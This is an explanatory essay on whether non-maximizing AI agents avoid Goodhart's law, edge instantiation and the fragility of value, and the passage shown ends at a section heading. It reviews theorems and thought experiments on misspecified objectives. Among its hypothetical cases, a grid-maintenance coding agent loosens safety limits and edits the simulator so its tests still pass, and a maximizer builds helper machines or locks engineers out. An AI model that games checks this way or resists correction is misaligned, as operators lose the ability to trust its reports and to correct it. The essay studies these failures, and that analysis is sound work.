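# Do agents that do not maximize escape Goodhart's law and the fragility of value?

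## What are Goodhart's law, edge instantiation and the fragility of value?

Goodhart's law, edge instantiation and the fragility of value are three arguments about what happens when someone pursues a slightly wrong target with great skill. Goodhart's law comes from monetary economics and holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it to guide their decisions. The other two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who applied a similar worry to machines far more capable than people. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, the three arguments support the conclusion that a powerful system whose objective is nearly right may still produce a future in which almost everything people care about is gone.

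### Terms

An objective is the result that a person or system aims at. A school's objective might be that its pupils read well. Schools cannot observe that directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective, such as marks in a reading test. A maximizer is an agent that picks, from all the options it can find, the one that scores highest on a fixed objective. For example, navigation software may compare every route and return the quickest. People and machines often use mild optimization instead, which is any method that improves on a baseline without seeking the highest possible score. A cook does this when they adjust last week's recipe until it tastes better and then stop.

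In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to situations. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. Developers might show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and train the network to predict those preferences. In best-of-n sampling, a system produces n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. For example, a model might draft 100 replies to a customer and send the one that the reward model scores highest.

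KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)). A coin that always lands heads is one bit away from a fair coin, since log₂(1/0.5) = 1. Developers use KL divergence to keep the new policy close to the old one while training raises the reward model's score. Best-of-n sampling moves a policy by ln n − (n−1)/n nats when no two outputs tie, which is about 3.6 nats for 100 samples (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Overoptimization is optimization that continues past the point where the true objective begins to fall.

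### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law is usually stated more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This statement covers several different mechanisms, and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, separated four of them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) described them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so admits only states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold.

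In regressional Goodhart, the simplest case, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise. A state with a very high score probably has both a high value of G and high noise, so a regulator who selects for M selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of metric avoids this, because any inexact metric diverges from the goal in the tail of the distribution. The damage is limited, however, because states with high scores still tend to be better than states with low ones, though not as good as they appear.

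Extremal Goodhart is more serious. It occurs when optimization reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the target. Sometimes the cause is that the model was only an approximation. A straight line, for example, may fit a curve well over the observed range and badly beyond it. In other cases the actual relationship changes past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which changes the relation between measured wind and storm damage at the top of the scale. Another common example is the human taste for sugar, which tracked nutrition fairly well where sweet food was scarce but does not in a supermarket.

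A geometric picture that goes back to Garrabrant shows how a strong correlation can hold almost everywhere and still fail at the extreme. Suppose that proxy and goal both follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, but that only combinations within a circle of radius 5 centred on zero are possible. An option that scores 3 on the proxy has a true value of about 2.4 on average, so selecting by the proxy works well there. At a proxy score of 4.9, no possible option has a true value above 1. At the highest possible score, 5, the true value is exactly zero, which is the average across all options. A regulator who sampled a few thousand options would almost never see scores this extreme, and so would have good reason to trust the proxy.

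Causal Goodhart arises when somebody acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, a teacher who changes the marks in the register raises the average without teaching the students anything. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some residents began breeding cobras to collect it.

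The regressional and extremal forms matter most for whether a non-maximizing agent is safer. Both result from selection alone, without anyone tampering with the measure or scheming against it. They differ in how bad they get as selection becomes stronger, and much of the later dispute is about which of them a capable AI system would encounter.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a precise version of the regressional form in decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the client should expect the recommended option to be worth less than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favours those that happen to be too high.

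The proof compares the option with the highest estimate (the pick) with the option that is truly best. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The pick's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So on average the pick is overrated, or at least not underrated.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the true values of 100 options are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An evaluator sees each true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The apparent values then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best-looking option appears to be worth 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5, on average. Because true value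 and error contribute equally to the spread, each accounts on average for half of any given apparent value, so this option is really worth only about 1.8.

| Options considered | Apparent value of the pick | True value of the pick | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A wider search increases the overestimate, from 1.1 with ten options to 2.7 with ten thousand, but it also leads to a better pick. Choosing at random would yield 0 on average, while trusting the flawed scores yields steadily more as the list grows. When errors are this well behaved, the curse is a reason to distrust the forecast but not to stop optimizing.

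Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, hold the true values fixed. When every option is worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than the original article suggested. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, rather than the article's 0.22, and a 73% chance of choosing the best option. If the same mistaken oil price inflates every estimate, the ranking doesn't change, and the extra disappointment from selection disappears, because it comes from errors that differ between options.

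Choosing the option with the highest estimate favors the options that the evaluator understands least. For example, an evaluator might compare five familiar projects, each truly worth 10, with five obscure ones, each worth nothing. The estimates are typically off by 1 for the familiar projects and by 30 for the obscure ones. If the errors are normal and independent, one of the worthless projects gets the highest estimate almost nine times in ten.

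Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they called "disciplined skepticism", is to start with a prior belief about how valuable such options usually are and pull each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. In the example with 100 options, this halves every score, which corrects the forecast without changing the choice. With the ten projects it would also change the choice, because the noisy estimates for the obscure projects would shrink almost to the prior. The remedy works if the prior and the error sizes are right. Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, asks where the analyst is supposed to get those probability distributions, which is hard to answer for an agent that considers options unlike any that came before.

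### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. Let V be what people value and U the objective they manage to give an AI system. Even if U matches V well on average, an agent that searches powerfully for high values of U will tend to choose options where U is higher than V, because errors that overstate an option's value also raise its score. This can happen even if the agent understands people and bears them no ill will.

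The combination is worse than its statistical half because the error now lies in the objective itself. An analyst who overrates an oil field can correct the estimate by drilling more test wells, but better information does not help an agent whose objective is wrong. Yudkowsky imagines designers who define human good in terms of what human brains most want. While the system knows little about brains, it remains uncertain and pays attention when people protest. Once it has studied brains thoroughly, it concludes that giving everyone heroin best satisfies the definition. Because it is no longer uncertain about the definition, it learns nothing more from the protests.

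One possible fix is for the system to treat its objective as only an estimate of what people value and avoid options it is unsure about. Yudkowsky replies that someone must then define "unsure". If the system's uncertainty estimate misses even a few of the places where U and V diverge, a wide enough search will find them. He applies the same objection to the Bayesian remedy, since its prior can also be flawed.

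None of this is a theorem, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet spelled out exactly when Goodhart's curse applies. The table above is a counterexample to the crudest version, because a very strong optimizer still finds better and better options using a proxy that is half noise. A disaster requires some further condition, such as a relation between proxy and goal that breaks down at high scores, as in the extremal form, or heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are common enough to dominate when high scores are selected.

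### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki article *Edge instantiation* gives a reason to expect the relation to break down. In optimization problems generally, the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme of the space of solutions. A designer who writes a scoring rule usually has an ordinary, central example in mind, but the option that maximizes the rule will typically be a strange example of the intended thing, or not an example of it at all.

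Yudkowsky's main example comes from a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, to train an AI system to recognize smiling people and give it the goal of making humans smile, as a way of making them happy. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiling faces. More smiles score higher, and because matter is limited, making each face smaller allows more of them. The score doesn't depend on a face's size or on whether it belongs to a person, so the optimum has the smallest faces that still count. Yudkowsky credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every feature the objective leaves out to an extreme value. Ambiguity alone would be less dangerous. If "smile" covered a wide range of things and the system chose among them at random,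 it might well choose something harmless, whereas optimization systematically selects an extreme case.

Optimizing the world for smiles would eliminate happiness, even though optimizing it for human happiness would produce far more smiles than there are now. A designer could therefore confirm that happy people smile, and even that happier people smile more, without learning anything about what a world with the most smiles would be like.

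Hibbard objected that the example assumed a stupid machine. In a reply quoted in Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories*, he wrote that his system would recognize human expressions more accurately than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures of faces. Yudkowsky answered that telling two images apart is trivial, since their pixels differ, but that a network trained on photographs to sort new images into smiles and non-smiles might learn a different boundary from the one its designers intended. Hibbard's objection still has some force, because how well a learned concept holds up at the extremes is an empirical question, and the thought experiment assumes a failure without demonstrating it.

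Yudkowsky also claims that simple patches will not solve the problem, because each one rules out one extreme solution and makes another the new optimum. In his version of the sorcerer's apprentice, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because more water scores higher. If the designer forbids the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can use those 50 kilograms to build other machines that move the water. If the designer instead awards a score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, extra water earns nothing, but a machine that maximizes its expected score can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that refill the cauldron in case one of them breaks down.

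Yudkowsky presents this resistance to patches as a hypothesis, based on a series of proposals that failed when he and others examined them. He also suggests some possible solutions. Designers could write an objective that covers everything people care about, so that optimizing it would not sacrifice values it left out. They could also build agents that avoid large effects of any kind, or agents that do not optimize to an extreme at any stage of their reasoning. He regarded the last option as an open problem, because even a single step that ranks candidate plans and takes the top one may bring the extremes back.

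### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, published on the blog Overcoming Bias in January 2009, addresses how much would be lost if an objective left something out. He wrote that any future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

His best-known example is boredom. People do not want to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience, by its own standards, and replay it forever across all the space it can reach. That experience could contain everything else people care about, and they would still find the result pointless.

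Yudkowsky gives two more cases. One mind values the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether those feelings refer to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another mind pursues real discoveries and achievements but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He also says that some losses would leave a good deal of value intact, but that more than one kind of loss would be enough by itself to destroy all of it.

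The claim that value is fragile is stronger than the claim that human values are complex. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people appear to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The length of such a list makes the objective hard to write down, but it doesn't follow that an incomplete version would be worthless. If the worth of a future were the sum of ten equally important goods, leaving one out of the objective would lose a tenth of the total. Yudkowsky's examples describe something closer to a product, in which the total is zero if any one factor is zero, however large the others are.

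That structure would do little harm without strong optimization. Somebody who cared slightly too little about novelty would live a somewhat repetitive life, and habit, circumstance and other people would still supply some variety. In the boredom example, variety disappears entirely because the mind spends all its resources on the experience that scores highest and leaves none for anything else. Edge instantiation is the mechanism that eliminates the variety, and the fragility of value concerns how much value is lost as a result.

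Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that any intelligent being would come to dislike repetition, since exploring is useful. He answered that a maximizer would explore only while exploring was useful, and would then repeat the best option it had found. The human desire for constant novelty for its own sake is a particular product of evolution. Yudkowsky said that he would welcome a galaxy of beings whose lives he could not understand, and would consider that future a success, but he argued that only a mind that already values variety would bring it about.

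The essay states this position more than it proves it. Yudkowsky says the full defence rests on about three quarters of what he had written for the blog until then, and the essay contains no model of how value depends on its parts. He instead describes imagined futures and expects readers to find them empty. Later writers have restated the claim more carefully, but its original form already combines a view about what makes a future good with a view about how a powerful agent behaves.

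Shard theory is an account of how learning forms values in people and AI systems. Its proponents, chiefly Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, dispute the view about behaviour. They hold that these arguments describe agents that maximize a single score. In their view, an agent need not fail in this way if it has many contextual values, which are learned influences on decisions that are each active only in some situations.

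## Which steps of these arguments assume an agent that maximizes?

The arguments in the previous section draw on five premises, and only one of them is about taking the highest-scoring option. Selecting strongly for a high score, without taking the highest, is sometimes enough to cause the same failure, so an agent doesn't escape every argument merely by not maximizing.

### Five premises

Suppose a delivery company uses software to plan its drivers' schedules. The software always rates schedules by the number of parcels delivered (a fixed score). It compares millions of schedules, including some that no human planner would think of (a wide search), and adopts the one with the highest rating (top choice). Some of the schedules deliver many parcels by leaving drivers no time to sleep, and the rating doesn't account for sleep (a reachable error). A schedule with no time for sleep is far worse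 than one with slightly too little, because exhausted drivers crash (a collapse of value).

| Argument | Fixed score | Wide search | Top choice | Reachable error | Collapse of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | For a single decision | No, but it increases the overestimate | No, favouring high scores is enough | Yes, though random noise will do | No |
| Extremal Goodhart | Yes | Yes | No, a very high threshold is enough | Yes | Only for a disaster |
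| Edge instantiation | Yes | Yes | Yes, at some stage of the reasoning | Yes | Only for a disaster |
| Fragility of value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The optimizer's curse affects any agent that favours high estimates. In the earlier example with 100 options, the top pick was estimated to be worth 3.5 but was actually worth 1.8. An agent that chose at random among the ten best-looking options would expect about 2.5 and get about 1.2. It would be less disappointed than the maximizer but would end up with a worse option.

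Extremal Goodhart does not need a maximizer either. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator applies only a threshold. In the earlier circle example, a threshold of 3 would give an average true value of about 2.6, while a threshold of 4.9 would never give more than 1. The danger depends on how extreme the selected values are, and a maximizer selects the most extreme value its search can find.

An agent that accepts any good enough plan can still choose an extreme one, although edge instantiation concerns the maximum itself and so seems the easiest argument to avoid. Yudkowsky considered an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 out of 1. If the task is to fill a cauldron, carrying four buckets of water passes this test, but so does flooding the room. Which plan the agent adopts depends on how it comes up with candidates. If it proposes the plans that take up the least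 disk space first, it might reach the flood before the buckets. The agent might also build a second machine that does maximize, since that could be a good enough way to fill a cauldron. These possibilities don't show that extreme plans are likely, since an agent that drew its candidates from what people usually do with buckets would rarely consider a flood.

The fixed score can be a decision criterion that a system learned in training, not only a formula that somebody wrote down. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, discusses systems that behave well during development and badly once they have more options, and notes that this can also happen with a learned criterion. The classical arguments depend on the system applying the same criterion to unfamiliar options as to familiar ones. An agent whose values are active only in some situations might not do so.

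Maximizing is harmless when the score is right, as Yudkowsky grants. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn and is unsure whether its true reward is for time on the left square or time on the right. Suppose that it has ten turns, gives the left square a 60% chance, and loses no time travelling. If every turn is worth the same, staying on the left for all ten has the highest expected reward, 6, and is not a mistake. If the reward is instead the square root of the time spent, staying on the left has an expected reward of 1.90, while seven turns on the left and three on the right have one of 2.28. A maximizer that knows about the diminishing returns will therefore divide its time. The essay concludes that people fear Goodhart's law because they know that the score leaves out something important, such as diminishing returns.

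*Value is Fragile* combines the collapse of value with the other four premises. Its argument about boredom is explicitly about expected utility maximizers, which choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. It also claims, without assuming a maximizer, that valuable things exist because something that values them acts to create them. If so, agents that maximized nothing might still leave the future without much that people care about, because they wanted other things.

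### Dividing limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model in which incomplete objectives cause harm. A person cares about L attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but a resource constraint stops them from all increasing forever. The robot changes the world gradually, improving a proxy that depends only on the attributes it was told about.

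For example, suppose that twelve units of a resource are divided among three goods, that the true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, and that the proxy counts only the first two. The true value is highest when each good gets four units, which gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The proxy is highest when the first two goods get six units each and the third gets none. The true value is then 2 × √6, or about 4.9, which is 18% below the maximum.

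If the value of each good is instead the natural logarithm of its amount, the even split is worth 4.16 and the loss has no limit, because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the amounts, so this version matches the product-like picture behind *Value is Fragile*. The table shows what happens as the robot moves more of the third good's four units to the other two.

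| Share of the third good moved away | Units of each good | Total with square roots | Total with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 10% | 4.2, 4.2, 3.6 | 6.00 | 4.15 |
| 50% | 5, 5, 2 | 5.89 | 3.91 |
| 90% | 5.8, 5.8, 0.4 | 5.45 | 2.60 |
| 99% | 5.98, 5.98, 0.04 | 5.09 | 0.36 |
| All | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | Falls without limit |

Moving a tenth of the third good lowers the total value by less than 0.1% with square roots and by about 0.2% with logarithms. The loss is small because, at the best allocation, an extra unit is worth the same wherever it goes. Up to that point, a robot with the wrong objective does almost no harm under either kind of value. The two cases differ greatly only when the robot takes nearly all of the third good, and even that would do no harm if each unit of every good were always worth the same. The damage therefore depends on both how far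 the optimization goes and how value responds to scarcity.

If the world starts out badly arranged, the wrong objective helps at first. Suppose the first two goods begin with two units each and the third with eight, and the true value is the sum of their square roots. The true value rises from 5.66 to 6 as the robot evens out the amounts, then falls to 4.9 if the robot continues until the third good is gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in an example about a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy measures only the first two. Total utility rises, levels off and then drops below where it began. The same happens for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

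Two theorems generalize these examples. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one of these attributes were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This result alone does not imply a disaster, as the square-root example illustrates.

The other theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. It assumes that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually brings utility down to any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof considers the state with the highest proxy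 score among those at or above the chosen level. The robot can always score higher by taking a little more from the omitted attribute, so it ends up below that level. The logarithmic example meets these conditions if each attribute is the logarithm of an amount. With square roots, the damage is limited because no amount can fall below zero.

These results don't depend on how the robot searches, whether it compares every possible allocation at the start or only takes small steps. The model only requires that the robot keep going until the proxy reaches its highest possible value or grows without limit. An agent can therefore cause all of this harm without being a maximizer in the sense of comparing every option, if it never stops improving the same incomplete score. A mild optimizer that stopped halfway would avoid most of the loss in the table.

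Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing how the robot or the person behaves. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange, because the designers would have to protect things that they failed to list. The person can instead keep revising the proxy, but that alone guarantees nothing. A wasteful robot might destroy much of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe instruction to such a robot would be to switch off at once.

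The guarantee improves if the robot never wastes resources. The person can then tell it to work on the attributes where an extra unit of resource currently does the most good, and choose again once the situation has changed. In the example that starts with two, two and eight units, this means promoting the first two goods and stopping when all three are at four. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not prevent them from changing its objective. A robot that would ruin the third good under a fixed proxy then does no harm, because people revise the proxy in time.

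The model assumes that attributes always compete for resources, so lowering one makes room for more of another. This is not true of everything people care about. A farm that maximizes its harvests over many years has a reason to protect the soil even if its objective doesn't mention soil. The theorems exclude such cases. The agent has this kind of reason to protect something only while it still needs it. If the farm found a cheaper way to grow crops without that soil, it would no longer have this reason to look after it.

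### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a more general argument, which covers any objective that scores outcomes. It calls these objectives consequentialist and contrasts them with deontological objectives, which score the actions themselves. For example, training a system to imitate what people do uses a deontological objective, while rewarding it for curing cancer, by whatever means, uses a consequentialist one.

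In their model, the designer's true preferences are a reward function r* that gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent an approximation, the proxy r̂. The agent is a strict maximizer. It knows exactly how likely each of its policies is to produce each outcome, and it executes the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorant agent. The first picks a policy without knowing anything about the world or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call the best expected result of such a policy the contemporary value, V₀. The second agent understands the world perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that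 maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. The best expected result in this case is the primordial value, V̄, and the true reward varies around it with standard deviation σ̄.

A result counts as catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Because this definition is relative, a result below the threshold may not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. If V† is close to V₀, a result only slightly worse than the baseline qualifies. The argument is most alarming when V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher, which is the situation the three researchers have in mind.

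Their first theorem states how much a proxy must convey about the true reward for the agent to reach the safety threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the two reward functions, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. On the right, D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. It is large when random outcomes are much worse than the safety threshold. The number p measures attainability. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in, and p is the largest of these averages.

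A simplified version of the proof shows why attainability matters so much. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a thousand groups, and only one group turns out to be possible. The agent will know which group that is, but the designer must specify the reward function beforehand. So in nearly every group, the outcome with the highest proxy reward has to be safe. Because knowing about one outcome doesn't help the designer judge any other, this takes about a thousand times as much information as it would for a single group.

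If the safety threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an average attainability above one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information about the designer's preferences, or roughly 290 megabytes. That is a lot of human judgement, but not an impossible amount of data. Making random outcomes far worse adds little to the requirement, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Even if V̄ + σ̄/2 were 10⁻³⁰, the divergence would be only about 49 bits. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends mainly on how unlikely any particular safe outcome is to be possible.

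Marklund and colleagues argue that in practice the requirement would be enormous. For a coding agent, they take an outcome to be the entire future sequence of requests, data and test logs. Specifying one such sequence might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of them. This estimate seems too pessimistic, because the designer only needs to identify a safe outcome, not describe it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick one out, and terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

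They also describe a failure that is much easier to picture. An electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards it for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The company now has fewer outages and good test results, but a much higher risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that took random actions would be unlikely to cause this, since it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

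This example does not require an exact maximizer. A moderately capable agent that tried several ways of reducing outages and kept the first one that worked might also loosen the safety limits. The researchers acknowledge that the company could add a rule against that trick, but they doubt that anyone could list every such trick in advance. The example supports the worry about outcome-based objectives without relying on the theorem, and it would also apply to some agents that the theorem does not cover.

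### Why limited capability can help

Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result about agents that don't optimize fully, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of always executing the policy with the highest score, the agent now chooses among policies with certain probabilities. It starts from P₀, which gives equal probability to every policy that looks best to someone with no information about the world or the designer. It then picks the distribution P that maximizes

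λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

The number λ is the optimization pressure. Suppose two starting policies have expected proxy rewards that differ by 1. With λ = 0, the agent chooses each with a probability of 50%. It chooses the higher-scoring policy with a probability of 73% when λ = 1, and almost every time when λ = 10.

The theorem states that even if the designer can communicate only a tiny amount of information, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value, provided that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy that is the sum of a scaled-down true reward and random noise. The noise has no tendency to favour bad policies, so slightly favouring policies that score well on the proxy also slightly favours policies with higher true value. Constrained optimization of a very poor proxy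 can therefore be better than no optimization.

Gentle optimization of a proxy can still be unsafe. The theorem guarantees that a helpful proxy exists, but the designer's proxy might have systematic errors, so that high scores go with bad results from the start. The theorem also doesn't give a minimum improvement or a way to tell when optimization has become too strong. More informative guarantees need further assumptions about the proxy's errors or about how far the agent may move from its starting policy. Later work on KL limits supplies such assumptions.

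### What the catastrophe theorem depends on

The proof of the first theorem requires exact maximization. The agent must know the true probabilities and take the best policy it has, however unusual. Without this assumption the lower bound on information no longer follows, and Goldilocks' Law gives cases where a proxy with far too little information still leads to a good result. The theorem does not establish how far below the maximum an agent must stay to be safe, and a system that is close to maximizing might do just as badly.

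The requirement that the designer fix the objective in advance is equally important. In the version with groups of outcomes, a designer who learns which group is possible before choosing the reward function doesn't need to prepare for the others. In the numerical example, the lower bound then drops from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3. Marklund and colleagues recognize that feedback could reduce how much the designer must specify in advance, whether people correct the agent as it works or the agent asks them about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. People would have to recognize a bad outcome before it was irreversible, and the agent would have to keep accepting their corrections.

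The theorem does not cover deontological objectives, because they can penalize an action regardless of its result. The electricity company could forbid its agent to edit the simulator, and fewer outages would not offset a violation. Such a rule might still have gaps. Whether systems that follow such rules can do the most valuable work is a separate question.

The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes. It means that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, even if the two differ only in a single line of a log file. Real reward models are useful because they generalize from examples that people have judged. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound has the same form, except that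 p now measures how attainable a whole cell is.

This can make a large difference. If "the grid runs normally and nobody gets hurt" were a single cell that the agent could bring about in half of all possible worlds, the bound in the example would be less than five bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. In the extreme case, where each policy leads to one outcome for certain and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members. But an exact sequence of requests and log entries may be impossible for a trivial reason, such as a customer writing on Tuesday rather than Monday, while a nearly identical and equally safe sequence remains possible. The broader the categories people care about, the less this reply helps.

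The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about, so that nothing about what is good can be inferred from what is possible. That assumption is doubtful for an agent working in a functioning human institution, where the current state is both attainable and reasonably good. An instruction to keep things roughly as they are would take few bits to specify. A strict maximizer might still follow it in a bizarre way, for example by locking out the engineers so that nobody could ever change the code, much as Yudkowsky's machine builds helpers to guard a cauldron that is already full. An agent that treated the instruction as a reason to leave the code alone would have no motive to do this.

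Finally, the gap between V₀ and V̄ is an assumption. The simplified version of the proof assumes that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random attainable outcome. The example of the two robots makes this plausible for a superintelligent agent with an arbitrary objective, but it is the same kind of judgement that readers of *Value is Fragile* have to make about imagined futures. The theorem shows how much information is needed to avoid the bad region if most of what a powerful agent could bring about is nearly worthless.

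Marklund and colleagues do not claim that current AI systems meet all these conditions. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its behaviour, and developers commonly stop it before the reward reaches its maximum, then deploy the network unchanged. The deployed network does not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective, though it might behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work. Shard theory is one account of what a trained network might do instead of optimizing such an objective.

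## Would an agent with contextual values exploit flaws in its own values?

In a series of essays from 2022, Turner argued that an agent with contextual values would not deliberately exploit flaws in those values. He reasoned that an agent that cares about diamonds has no reason to look for plans that merely make it expect diamonds, because carrying them out would leave it with fewer diamonds. The agent may still make mistakes without searching for them. This is fairly convincing as an argument about self-deception, but it depends on how well the agent knows its own weaknesses, and it could also apply to some maximizers.

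### Values as influences on decisions

Turner calls a contextual value a shard. His main example is a person who values candy. Their candy shard might consist of a few thousand small rules, shaped by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences over a lifetime. One rule makes the person grab candy when they see it. Another makes getting candy a goal when the person is hungry, low on sugar and already considering a plan that would bring candy within reach. A third might make the person's mouth water when they are slightly hungry and hear the word "candy".

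On this account, a value can survive many small changes as long as its central concept stays roughly the same. Someone who lost the mouth-watering rule would still value candy, and so would someone whose rules responded to the word "sweets" instead, or to a different level of hunger. But if the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry. Turner also compares two students, one slightly more interested in grades and the other in learning. They make different choices from day to day, but both will probably get good grades and learn a lot.

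A shard that misfires in a situation the agent never enters does no harm. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will avoid the house and try to change. Charles Foster, who commented on drafts of the essays, pointed out that context can also make an agent less safe, because a value of protecting people that it learned in one setting might not activate in another.

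Turner describes an agent's policy as a function π: C → A, which assigns actions to mental contexts. A shard is a part of this policy that makes some actions more likely in some contexts, whereas a utility function takes an outcome and returns a number. Turner therefore calls "maximize my candy value" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as taking the square root of a word. A scientist could measure how strongly the neurons in the candy shard fire and search for the situation that makes them fire most, but would probably find a bizarre stimulus rather than a future with lots of candy.

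Turner grants that the complaint is partly pedantic, since people who talk about maximizing their values usually mean doing as well as possible by what they care about. The complaint also doesn't apply to every shard. In his sketch of a planning agent, a diamond shard rates the predicted consequences of a plan, and a program could search for the plan with the highest rating. The dispute about reflection is partly about whether an agent would summarize its shards as a single goal and then maximize that goal.

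### Grader-optimization and the two children

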